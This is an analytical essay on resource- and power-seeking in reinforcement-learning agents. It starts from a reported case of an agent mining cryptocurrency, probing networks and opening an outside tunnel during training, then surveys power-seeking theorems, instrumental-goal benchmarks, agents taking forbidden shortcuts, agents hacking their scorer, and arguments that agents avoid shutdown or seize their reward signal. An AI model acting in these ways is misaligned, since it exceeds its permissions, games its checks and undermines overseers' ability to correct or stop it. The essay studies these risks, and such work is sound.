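Each reinforcement-learning task consisted of a written description, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and a set of tests for the finished program. The team selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates. The agent read files, ran commands and edited code over many turns. The team kept the test files out of the sandbox until the agent had finished, and the agent earned a positive reward only if its work passed every test.

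A single run can contain thousands of words, so the team divided it into chunks, each usually ending with a command. They then gave chunk $k$ a share of the final reward:

$$G_k = \gamma^{\Delta_k}\,R_{\text{final}}$$

$R_{\text{final}}$ is the reward at the end of the run, and $\Delta_k$ is the number of chunks between chunk $k$ and the end. If γ were 0.95, a command ten chunks before the end would receive about 60 percent of the final reward. The formula does not measure what the command contributed, so if an agent mined for a while and then passed its tests, the mining commands would be rewarded too.

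### How the team noticed

The first sign came early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The training curves gave no earlier sign. The reward would not have revealed the mining, because a test that checks a finished program gives the same result whether or not the agent has also been mining.

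Wang and colleagues at first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had issued the commands that led to the traffic, though its task instructions did not include them. In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection from inside Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the controls on incoming traffic.

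The team responded by changing the training data. They collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built a system that plants traps in ordinary tasks, such as a malicious file in a code repository or a tempting reason to modify protected system files. They then produced example runs in which the agent avoids the traps, for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They do not describe adding a penalty to the reward, and their published scores cover coding, tool use and general tasks, not the new security scenarios. Their sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access, but they do not explain why the traffic still got out.

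It is also unclear which model did the mining. The passage says only "the agent", not ROME. It mentions reinforcement-learning records, but it appears in the part of the paper about preparing data. For that work, the team also ran other companies' models on the same kinds of tasks. If one of those models did the mining, ROME's reward function had nothing to do with it.

### Did mining raise the reward?

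The story reached the general press in March 2026, and some accounts offered explanations for ROME's behavior. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* suggests that reinforcement learning led ROME to explore sequences of actions that provided rewards. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) reports the researchers as saying that ROME took resources to pursue its training objective.

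The paper does not show this. It does not report the rewards for the runs that included mining or compare those runs with others. It comes closest when it calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". This phrase could mean that the agent mined to do its task better, or only that mining happened along the way. The paper does not define the phrase or offer evidence for either reading.

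The reward described in the paper gave an agent little reason to mine. If a processor earned 10 dollars a day, which is a generous estimate, it would earn about 7 cents in ten minutes, and the agent would still have to find something to buy that helped it pass the tests. Any money left at the end of the run would add nothing to the reward. Mining also takes extra commands, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, three extra chunks before a success would lower the return from the start of the run by 14 percent.

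Network access is a better candidate. An agent that reaches the internet might download a missing software package or find a published solution, and either could help it pass. Wang and colleagues write that the tasks did not require the unauthorised behaviour, but it could still have helped. However, the connection they describe gave an outside computer a way in, which an agent would not need for a download.

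Training could also have reinforced mining by accident, even if mining never raised the reward, because all the commands in a successful run share the credit. On average, a useless command gains nothing this way, because successful runs without it strengthen the alternatives. But a rare command can become more common by luck if it appears in a few successful runs.

### Competing explanations and the missing tests

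Under the definition used for the can-collecting robot, diverting processors is resource-seeking only if it raises later reward. The agent might have treated money or network access as a means to finish its task, and theorems on power-seeking give conditions under which such strategies are optimal. It could also have pursued money because it wrongly expected money to be useful.

The behaviour might instead have carried over from earlier training. Public code includes mining software, and system administrators often write about remote connections. A model trained on this material might produce similar commands when given access to a server's terminal, whether or not they help with the task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cautions that a seemingly instrumental action may come from ambiguous instructions or learned associations.

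The mining may also have come from random exploration. A language model's output is partly random, so over many runs it will sometimes issue odd commands, which training may never reinforce. The mining showed no clear pattern over time, which fits this explanation slightly better than a reward-driven one, since reward should make mining more frequent as training goes on. But the team's remark about timing is too brief to show which explanation is right.

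Someone outside the team might also have been responsible for the mining. The tasks came from public repositories, and a compromised package can start mining when an agent installs it. Hidden instructions in a file can also redirect an agent. The team found that the agent issued the commands, but that does not entirely rule out outside interference, because installing a package is also a command.

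These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Text before the commands | Frequency during reinforcement learning | Success rate if engineers block the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means to the task | A plan that connects money or access to the task | Rises | Falls |
| Carried over from earlier training | Little connection to the task | Present from the start | Unchanged |
| Exploration without reinforcement | Scattered, varied attempts | Stays rare | Unchanged |
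| Outside code or instructions | A suspect package or file | High on particular tasks | Unchanged |
| Accidental credit | Little connection to the task | Rises in some runs but not others | Unchanged |

Reading the full logs would be the easiest first step, since transcripts can help explain why an agent acted as it did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's finding that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face had put days of effort into tricking the program that scored them. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its actions, so the team would also need to repeat the runs.

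Researchers could give the same tasks to versions of ROME from before reinforcement learning and from several points during it, and count how often each version mined cryptocurrency. They could then train a second copy with the credit for mining commands set to zero. If mining was rare, these comparisons would take many runs. At one incident per thousand runs, a set of 10,000 runs would produce about 10 incidents, and even a threefold increase would produce only about 30. Training on text without any mining software would test the carry-over explanation directly, but would cost far more.

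### Testing reinforcement learning with written scenarios

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests under controlled conditions whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The title refers to a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. The test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims, and deception. A second language model judges the answers.

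Finished models differ in size, data and other training, so comparing them is a poor way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) instead gave the 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints of one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3-Think. Checkpoints are copies saved during training, and the model's developers had released them. The reinforcement-learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems, so the reward resembled ROME's.

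| Checkpoint | Scenarios with instrumental answers | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference tuning | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a decline, but most of the rise came during preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, before reinforcement learning began. The count stayed between 26 and 31 at the first five checkpoints of reinforcement learning, then rose to 35 at step 200, only six scenarios above the starting point. The two judge models agreed on just 55 percent of the answers at that step. The later fall is much larger. The rate also fell in the 32-billion-parameter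 version, from 35.5 percent after fine-tuning to 22.4 percent at the end, though the group did not test the points in between.

These results are evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers steadily makes a model more inclined towards instrumental goals. However, the method could exaggerate the decline, because the group cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. Reinforcement learning often makes a model reason for longer, so the later checkpoints may have reached the limit before they produced a plan. The group do not list this among their limitations.

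A written test also reveals little about what an agent would do with real processors. The model only describes a plan. It has nothing to take, and its answer brings it no gain or loss. The wording of some scenarios also encourages a bad answer. In one, an AI system is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks whether it would consider "indirect or subtle approaches" to managing disruption. None of the six categories is about acquiring computing power, the behaviour at issue in the mining episode. OLMo's training also rewarded correct answers, while ROME had to run commands over many turns.

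### Agents that can take the shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested agents on seven tasks in sandboxed terminals, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must submit a processor-heavy training job before a deadline. It can use its assigned account and request priority, or use someone else's account, which has a larger allowance. In another, cloud services are about to slow down for lack of budget, and the agent can take credits from another team without approval. A program checks what the agent changed in the sandbox, so the score does not depend mainly on the agent's explanation.

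Ten models attempted each of the seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and three of the tasks accounted for 73. The rate rose most when the researchers blocked the approved route, so that the agent could finish only by taking the shortcut. It was then 15.7 percentage points above the matching baseline, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the agent that success was critical did not have a comparable effect.

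In these tasks, the agents took the shortcut more often when they needed it, as an instrumental explanation predicts. The design also includes two conditions in which the agent is allowed to take the shortcut, but the shortcut helps in only one of them. A similar pair of conditions would be useful in studying the mining case, because an agent that mined just as often when money was useless could hardly be mining to help with its task.

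The ten models were finished products that differed in much more than their use of reinforcement learning, so the 5.1 percent does not show what that training contributed. Running the processor-allowance task on OLMo's saved checkpoints would test this more directly, provided the model can complete the task.

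## When a reward makes gathering resources worthwhile

The published evidence does not establish whether mining raised the agent's reward. In a simple enough case, arithmetic can show whether gathering resources does. In an invented example, a machine runs on a solar panel and earns a reward of 1 at each step. It can also spend one step moving the panel into better light, earning nothing during that step and 1.2 at every step afterwards.

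If the machine stays where it is, its return is

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

and if it moves the panel first, its return is

$$0+1.2\,\gamma+1.2\,\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Moving gives the higher return when 1.2γ is greater than 1, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.833. The last column of the table includes a one-time penalty of 1 for moving.

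| γ | Staying | Moving | Moving, with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 118.8 | 117.8 |

The charge makes staying the better choice at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99, where it would have to exceed 18.8 to do so. The panel, the light and the reward are the same in both rows, but the steps after the move carry more weight at 0.99.

A deadline has much the same effect as a low discount factor. If the job lasts a fixed number of steps and every step counts equally, the two choices earn the same reward over six steps, and moving earns more only on longer jobs. Moving is also worthwhile only if the extra power increases the reward. If the machine already had all the power it could use, moving would use up a step and bring no benefit.

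### The argument for any goal

The calculation depends on knowing the reward. Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that much the same behaviour should appear in advanced AI systems whatever their goals. They would protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

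The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly all of the final goals. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If that is right, high capability doesn't guarantee that a machine's goals are acceptable.

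As an argument that such machines would endanger people, this needs five premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal.
2. More energy, equipment, space or computing power would help with almost any goal.
3. Getting these things is worth what it costs.
4. Nothing in the goal counts heavily enough against taking them.
5. The system goes on taking them until too little is left for people.

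The machine with the panel meets the first four conditions at γ = 0.99, but nobody would call it dangerous, since the danger depends on the fifth.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there, and its action may use them up or produce more. Each region's final state receives a separate score, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest total. Because only the final state counts, the agent can gather resources first and work later without the penalty for delay that kept the panel in place at γ = 0.8.

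The main theorems concern a "cheap lunch", Benson-Tilsen and Soares's term for a series of actions in one region that gives back everything it uses and at some point yields more. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later return. But their definition strictly requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if one step is long enough to include both making them and getting the energy back.

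Suppose the state of some region doesn't affect the agent's score. If the agent can gain more resources from the region than it spends there, without interfering with its plans elsewhere, at least one best strategy does so. Another best strategy might leave the region alone. But if the extra resources make a higher score possible elsewhere, every best strategy takes resources from the region.

The same holds when the region does affect the score, provided the gain is large enough. Write $u$ for the best score the agent can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, $u'$ for the score it can reach with them, and Δ for the most that the region's own state can change the total. Every best strategy takes resources from the region if

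$$u' > u + \Delta.$$

If the resources would raise the score elsewhere from 100 to 120, the agent takes them when Δ is 15, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it takes them when Δ is 30.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 to a 1. It scores points for each 1 left at the end, with a different weight for each region. Suppose the home region starts as 1, 1, 0, 0 and the factory region as four 0s, and each 1 in the factory is worth one point.

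| Points for each 1 at home | Home at the end | Factory at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four burned | Four 1s | 4 |
| 0.25 | All four burned | Four 1s | 4 |
| 2 | Four 1s | One 1, three burned | 9 |

Without the home region's energy, the factory could finish with only two 1s, because the agent would have to burn one factory bit for each bit it changed. At a high weight, the energy flows the other way and the home region fills with 1s. The agent changes the home region in both cases, and anyone living there might want something other than a row of 1s.

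Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful machine would have reason to use any source of resources that yields a profit, even if better sources exist elsewhere. They estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They are replying to Frank Tipler, who argued that such machines would have no reason to take what people need because resources are abundant elsewhere in the universe. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser reached the same conclusion as Tipler because they expect the machines to trade and cooperate.

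Both replies are sound for an agent that finds the best strategy in a universe like this one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real algorithms use approximations and that their model is not suited to working out when a particular limited agent would start to behave this way.

### Power as the average of many rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, took a different approach. They fixed the surroundings and asked what the best policies for different reward functions have in common. They define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

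$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr]$$

$R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of state $s$ under that reward, as in the Bellman equation. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over draws of $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$ now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

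For example, a robot in a small hypothetical building stands at a junction with two doors. Once it enters a room marked "stay", it can never leave.

```
junction ──> cupboard (stay)
    │
    └──────> corridor ──> workshop (stay)
                 │
                 └──────> loading bay (stay)
```

Suppose the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1. From the cupboard, the robot can only collect the cupboard's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the cupboard's POWER is 1/2. From the corridor, it can choose the better of two rooms. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the corridor's POWER is 2/3. A robot that enters the corridor rather than the cupboard is therefore seeking POWER in Turner and colleagues' sense.

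The phrase "tend to" in the title refers to a count. Any three different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. The highest reward is in the cupboard in two of these and behind the corridor in the other four. If only the long-run average matters, the corridor is therefore the right choice in four of the six cases.

To prove such results in general, Turner and colleagues require a symmetry, meaning that some relabelling of the states turns the lasting outcomes behind one door into some or all of those behind the other. Here, swapping the names "cupboard" and "workshop" meets this requirement. Exchanging the rewards of those two rooms turns every reward function that favours the cupboard into one that favours the corridor, and different functions always give different results. Reward functions therefore cannot favour the cupboard more often than the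 corridor.

The margin grows with the number of rooms. If the corridor led to 99 rooms, taking it would be the right choice in 99 percent of the orders. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, shows that more symmetries can strengthen the tendency. In one toy example, the added symmetries raise the share of reward functions guaranteed to produce it from a half to three-quarters.

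The discount factor matters here as it did for the panel. The corridor route spends a step in the corridor before it reaches a room. With the random rewards above, the probability that the corridor is the better choice is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{6}.$$

When γ is 0, only the next step counts, and the corridor is no more likely to be right than the cupboard. The probability that the corridor is right is 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and approaches two-thirds as γ approaches 1.

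Being switched off is like entering the cupboard, because no other state can follow it. Turner and colleagues conclude that policies with the best long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its maze and ghosts but replacing its score with other reward functions. Under most of these, the best policy still avoids dying immediately, because dying leaves only the "game over" screen instead of thousands of reachable outcomes.

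Gathering resources fits the same pattern when it adds options without closing any. A robot with a full battery can usually go everywhere it could with a half-empty one, and further. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that when the discount factor is near 1, the best policies accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### Worth having or worth getting

Bostrom originally argued that because certain things would help with most goals, intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He writes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would likewise be foolish to stop and collect resources. As with a job of fewer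 than six steps in the panel example, the delay would set the agent back more than the resources would help.

Turner and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same gap. In one small environment, one action leads to a POWER of three-quarters and another to two-thirds. When rewards are drawn at random, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only one-third, so it is suboptimal for most reward functions.

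Gallow also tests the thesis with random goals. He assigns a random score to every complete way the world could go, without favouring any, and asks which actions would serve those scores best. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, even if one brings in resources. But in a series of choices, he finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose an agent must take one of five prizes, offered one per day. The first is its favourite in only one case out of five, so it passes up that prize in the other four.

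This bias differs from a bias towards survival or wealth. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If every plan is equally likely to be the best, the agent will probably play, because many more plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option.

The result for single choices is weaker than it looks, because a resource is useful only if there is a later step at which to use it. Gallow's argument also depends heavily on giving random scores to whole histories, so that a can the robot collects after recharging may score far higher or lower than the same can collected before. Allowing for this makes sense when a future agent's goals are unknown. A robot may have a goal that makes interrupting its work bad in itself. But a reward function that gives 1 for a can usually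 does so regardless of where the robot has been, so the only drawbacks of a detour to the charger are the time and energy it takes. Gallow's objection is therefore stronger against predictions about unknown minds than against a calculation from a reward that engineers have written down.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but questions how much the claim can predict, because options can't always be ranked by power. Suppose a delivery robot could have either a larger battery or a key to the lift. The battery would let it work longer on one floor, while the key would let it reach more floors but for fewer hours. Neither set of options contains a copy of the other, so the symmetry argument can't rank them. Predicting the robot's choice would require knowing what it delivers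 and where.

### Who chooses the goal, and how far the agent goes

Turner and colleagues' theorem counts every arrangement of the rewards equally, but engineers do not choose reward functions at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such results assume almost nothing about the designers and show at most that designers should use some judgement. He makes the same point about the bit universe, where the designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and resources would then flow into it.

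Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Omohundro predicted drives only where nobody had counteracted them, so the dispute is about how difficult they are to counteract.

The fusion project offers some evidence for each side, since a skilled team overlooked the strain on the machine but then dealt with it by adding one term to the reward. Thorstad would expect such repairs, and he argues that a threat is serious only if simple fixes cannot remove it. One of his suggestions is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and to reduce the act's score when that probability is low. However, the estimate would be a proxy, and a strong optimiser might find acts wrongly rated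 as safe.

Thorstad's most important distinction is between an agent that gathers some resources and one that gathers enough to disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems do not show that an agent will go that far. He hopes to receive his own salary every month, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

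The panel example can be extended to show how far gathering goes. Suppose the machine can move its panel again and again, and each move costs one step's reward and adds 0.2 to the reward for every later step. If it now earns $r$ per step, another move pays only while

$$r < \frac{0.2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.9 the limit is 1.8. Starting from 1, the machine makes four moves and then starts work; a fifth move would not change its return. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 19.8, and the machine makes 94 moves before it starts work.

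If each move instead multiplied the reward by 1.2, any discount factor above 0.833 would make another move worthwhile, however many the machine had already made, and it would never start work. In practice, the available sites and equipment would run out. Still, the calculation shows that runaway gathering requires gains that keep growing in proportion to what the machine already has, or a very heavy weight on the distant future.

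Thorstad also doubts the picture of an agent that can overpower humanity but is too simple to recognise or act on the reasons against doing so. He calls such an agent a wise fool. The reply from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it. Thorstad accepts that this might happen but says it needs an argument. The controllers in a solar panel or a tokamak are that simple, because nothing outside the reward affects what training favours, but they are nowhere near capable of overpowering anyone. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins, so its behaviour may depend on much more than its last reward function.

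### Where trained policies depart from the best ones

All these results describe the best possible policy, but training may produce a different one, partly because the agent may not discover the best one. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the person has the power to win. So they define a second version of POWER that uses only the policies an agent knows. In their example, a state with more options is worse for an agent that has little chance of discovering the useful ones. Physical controllers often face this problem. For example, a robot can't use a charger it has never found.

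Training can also produce a policy that pursues an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe systems that receive correct feedback throughout training but still pursue the wrong goal when conditions change. They use the term only when the system remains capable of the intended task. A robot that moves skilfully through a new building in pursuit of the wrong goal fits this definition, while one that can't find its way around has only failed to generalise.

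In one simulation by Shah and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid, earning a reward of 1 for each apple and losing 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which carry no reward but destroy a monster on contact. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested on episodes of 200 steps. Later in these longer episodes, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters, but it kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

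The shields were at first a resource in the same sense as the robot's charger, because they protected later reward. Once the monsters had gone, collecting shields only took time away from collecting apples. A theory of optimal policies would predict that an agent stops gathering a resource when it is no longer useful, but a trained policy can keep gathering it out of what amounts to habit.

Another simulation went wrong in the opposite direction. The agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. The best policy was to cut sparingly when trees were scarce. As the agent got better at chopping, it cut down nearly everything in most copies of the environment, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. It eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped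 out the trees for good, although a far-sighted optimal policy would have conserved them.

Alexander Turner, lead author of the theorem on POWER, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained agent need not represent reward or aim for it. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function that the trained system optimises internally. If they are right, a proof that gathering resources is optimal under some reward function does not establish that training on that reward will produce an agent that gathers them.

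Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a partial reply in 2023, in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*. They assume that training leaves an agent with some goal that fits the rewards it received, and then consider a new situation where the agent could be shut down. Many goals fit the training rewards equally well but value states the agent never visited differently. Applying the swapping argument to those states suggests that the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

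This makes the theory more relevant to trained agents, but it still assumes that they have goals and pursue them well in unfamiliar surroundings. Thorstad adds that the result concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that neither is the same as acquiring power.

### An agent that guards its own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement-learning agent would compete with people for all usable energy, whatever task its designers intended. Their summary in The Conversation starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

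The agent's experience so far doesn't show whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera records, because the two have always matched. To find out, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will find that its reward follows the camera. It then does best by keeping a 1 in front of the lens and protecting the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. It can always use more energy to reduce the remaining risk a little further.

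The argument applies only to an agent that keeps receiving reward, predicts it and plans to increase it. Few of the physical controllers described so far do all three. The fusion program computed no reward during real experiments, and the solar learner LinUCB did not plan ahead. If Turner's essay is right, even an advanced agent trained on reward might aim for something other than reward. The mechanism is most plausible for systems that keep learning from a reward signal while they operate and that model where the signal comes from.

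The agent must also take both explanations seriously. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that strong built-in beliefs about such details could prevent this, but no one has a reliable way to give the right belief to a system that learns its own model of the world.

Testing the two explanations must be cheap as well. Suppose the agent now earns 0.6 per step, the test costs it one step's reward, and it gives each explanation a probability of one half. If the camera turns out to be what counts, the agent can earn 1 per step from then on. The test is worth its cost when

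$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{0.4\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 0.6,$$

which means a discount factor above 0.75. At γ = 0.99 the expected gain is 19.8, so a far-sighted agent would have every reason to try it.

The claim about unlimited energy is harder to defend. Once the agent has a 1 in front of its camera, its reward cannot go any higher, and more energy can only make the signal last longer. If the signal has a probability $p$ of failing for good at each step, the expected return is

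$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

| Chance of failure per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | 91 | 909 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.99 | 99 | 5,000 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

At γ = 0.99, removing the last 1-in-10,000 risk raises the return by about 1 percent. At γ = 0.9999, it doubles the return. Extra protection always helps, as Cohen and colleagues say, but below γ = 1 each further reduction in risk eventually adds very little to the return. Even a small penalty for using energy would then make the agent stop adding protection.

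In the original thought experiment, though, the agent loses no reward by gathering resources. The machine with the panel gave up a step's reward each time it moved, but an agent with a 1 taped over its camera can send other machines to build power stations while still earning full reward. Even a tiny gain in safety is therefore worth having. This is the best defence of the claim about unlimited energy, and it makes the argument more worrying than an appeal to greed would.

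The risk created by gathering resources could still stop the agent. People who see it taking over power stations may try to switch it off, and a fight could destroy the camera. As long as that risk is larger than the risk from asteroids and cosmic rays, the agent does better by staying small and unnoticed. Cohen and colleagues assume that a sufficiently advanced agent could gain that much power and would beat humans in direct competition. Their conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which the thought experiment does not support.

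The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face went after the scoring program, not the power supply, so they resemble the agent with the piece of paper more than the agent with the fortress. An agent that could fool its camera but could not defeat the people around it would stop doing its job, and its owners could unplug it.

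## Pricing resources, limiting actions and penalising side effects

For the machine with the movable solar panel, a single penalty for moving prevented the move at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. A penalty of $p$ at every step spent in the better light would prevent it at both values if $p$ were at least 0.2, because moving increases total reward only if γ(1.2 − $p$) is greater than 1. This kind of penalty is the simplest remedy for unwanted resource use, and engineers have tested one on balloons about 20 kilometres up.

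### Pricing a balloon's battery

Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used balloons to provide internet access. The balloons couldn't push themselves sideways, so they could only steer by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing the right way. According to the documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, a simulator that Google released later, pumping air into the balloon to make it heavier uses a lot of energy, while letting air out to rise uses almost none. Solar panels recharge the battery by day, but the same battery runs the communications equipment. Candido (2020) points out in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that steering therefore leaves less power for the internet service.

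Marc Bellemare's group at Google and engineers at Loon described their learned controller in *Nature* in 2020. Its task was to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a ground station. The reward, in the form released with the simulator, is

$$r = p \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \le 50 \\ 0.4 \times 2^{-(x-50)/100} & \text{if } x > 50 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the distance to the station in kilometres. The factor $p$ is 1 unless the balloon is pumping air in to descend without surplus solar power, and then it falls as the pump draws more.

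Because $p$ multiplies the rest of the reward, the penalty for pumping depends on where the balloon is. If $p$ were 0.9, a step of pumping would reduce the reward by 0.1 inside the radius but by only 0.02 at a distance of 150 kilometres, where the reward before the penalty is 0.2. Crossing back into range raises the reward from 0.4 to 1. The balloon should therefore use power freely when it has drifted out of range and save it when it is in range.

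Loon tested this over the Pacific for 39 days, with the learned controller flying a group of balloons for nearly 3,000 hours in total. The older controller, StationSeeker, was a set of hand-written rules that engineers had tuned for years. These results come from notes on the paper by tkukurin (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*:

| Measure | Learned controller | StationSeeker |
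|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 79% | 72% |
| Power | 29 W | 33 W |
| Power at 50–100 km from the station | 55 W | 39 W |
| Time to return from there | 3.3 hours | 5.0 hours |

The learned controller stayed in range about an hour and forty minutes longer each day. Its power saving is less clear. The notes give 29 and 33 watts as the power used while in range. If that is right, heavier use out of range cancels the saving, and both controllers averaged between 34 and 35 watts. But Candido writes that the learned controller used less power overall, and *How to Drive a Balloon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the saving as 4 watts, so the 29 and 33 watt figures are probably averages for the whole trial.

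AI Business quotes a much larger gap from the same paper, 55.1 percent of time in range against 40.5 percent. That comparison is probably from simulation, where the team had deliberately included a high proportion of difficult winds, and the real winds were easier. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, the atmospheric scientist Scott Osprey says that disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped the balloons stay on station, and that the system might perform less well elsewhere. Both controllers flew near the equator, so this affects predictions about other places more than the comparison between the controllers.

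The energy penalty did not stop the controllers from gathering energy, and was not meant to. Greaves and Castro (2022), in *The Balloon Learning Environment*, report that learning agents sometimes descend in the afternoon to store potential energy. Solar power runs the pumping, and after dark the balloon can rise using almost no energy. This is resource-seeking, like the can-collecting robot's trip to its charger, and it needs a high discount factor. The simulated balloon makes a decision every three minutes, so a reward twelve hours away is 240 steps ahead. That reward keeps 79 percent of its weight at γ = 0.999 but only 9 percent at γ = 0.99.

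The penalty covers only pump power. Every position inside the radius earns the same reward, so a balloon 49 kilometres out scores as well as one overhead. Greaves and Castro show the learned controller staying near the edge of the area and present this as good planning, because StationSeeker headed for the centre and the wind then pushed it out. Saunders, Saeedi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation*, found similar behaviour in simulated latex balloons and called it reward hacking, since one unexpected gust can carry a balloon near the edge out of range. They made the reward rise towards the centre, and the balloons then spent more time steps in range on average in weather not used in training.

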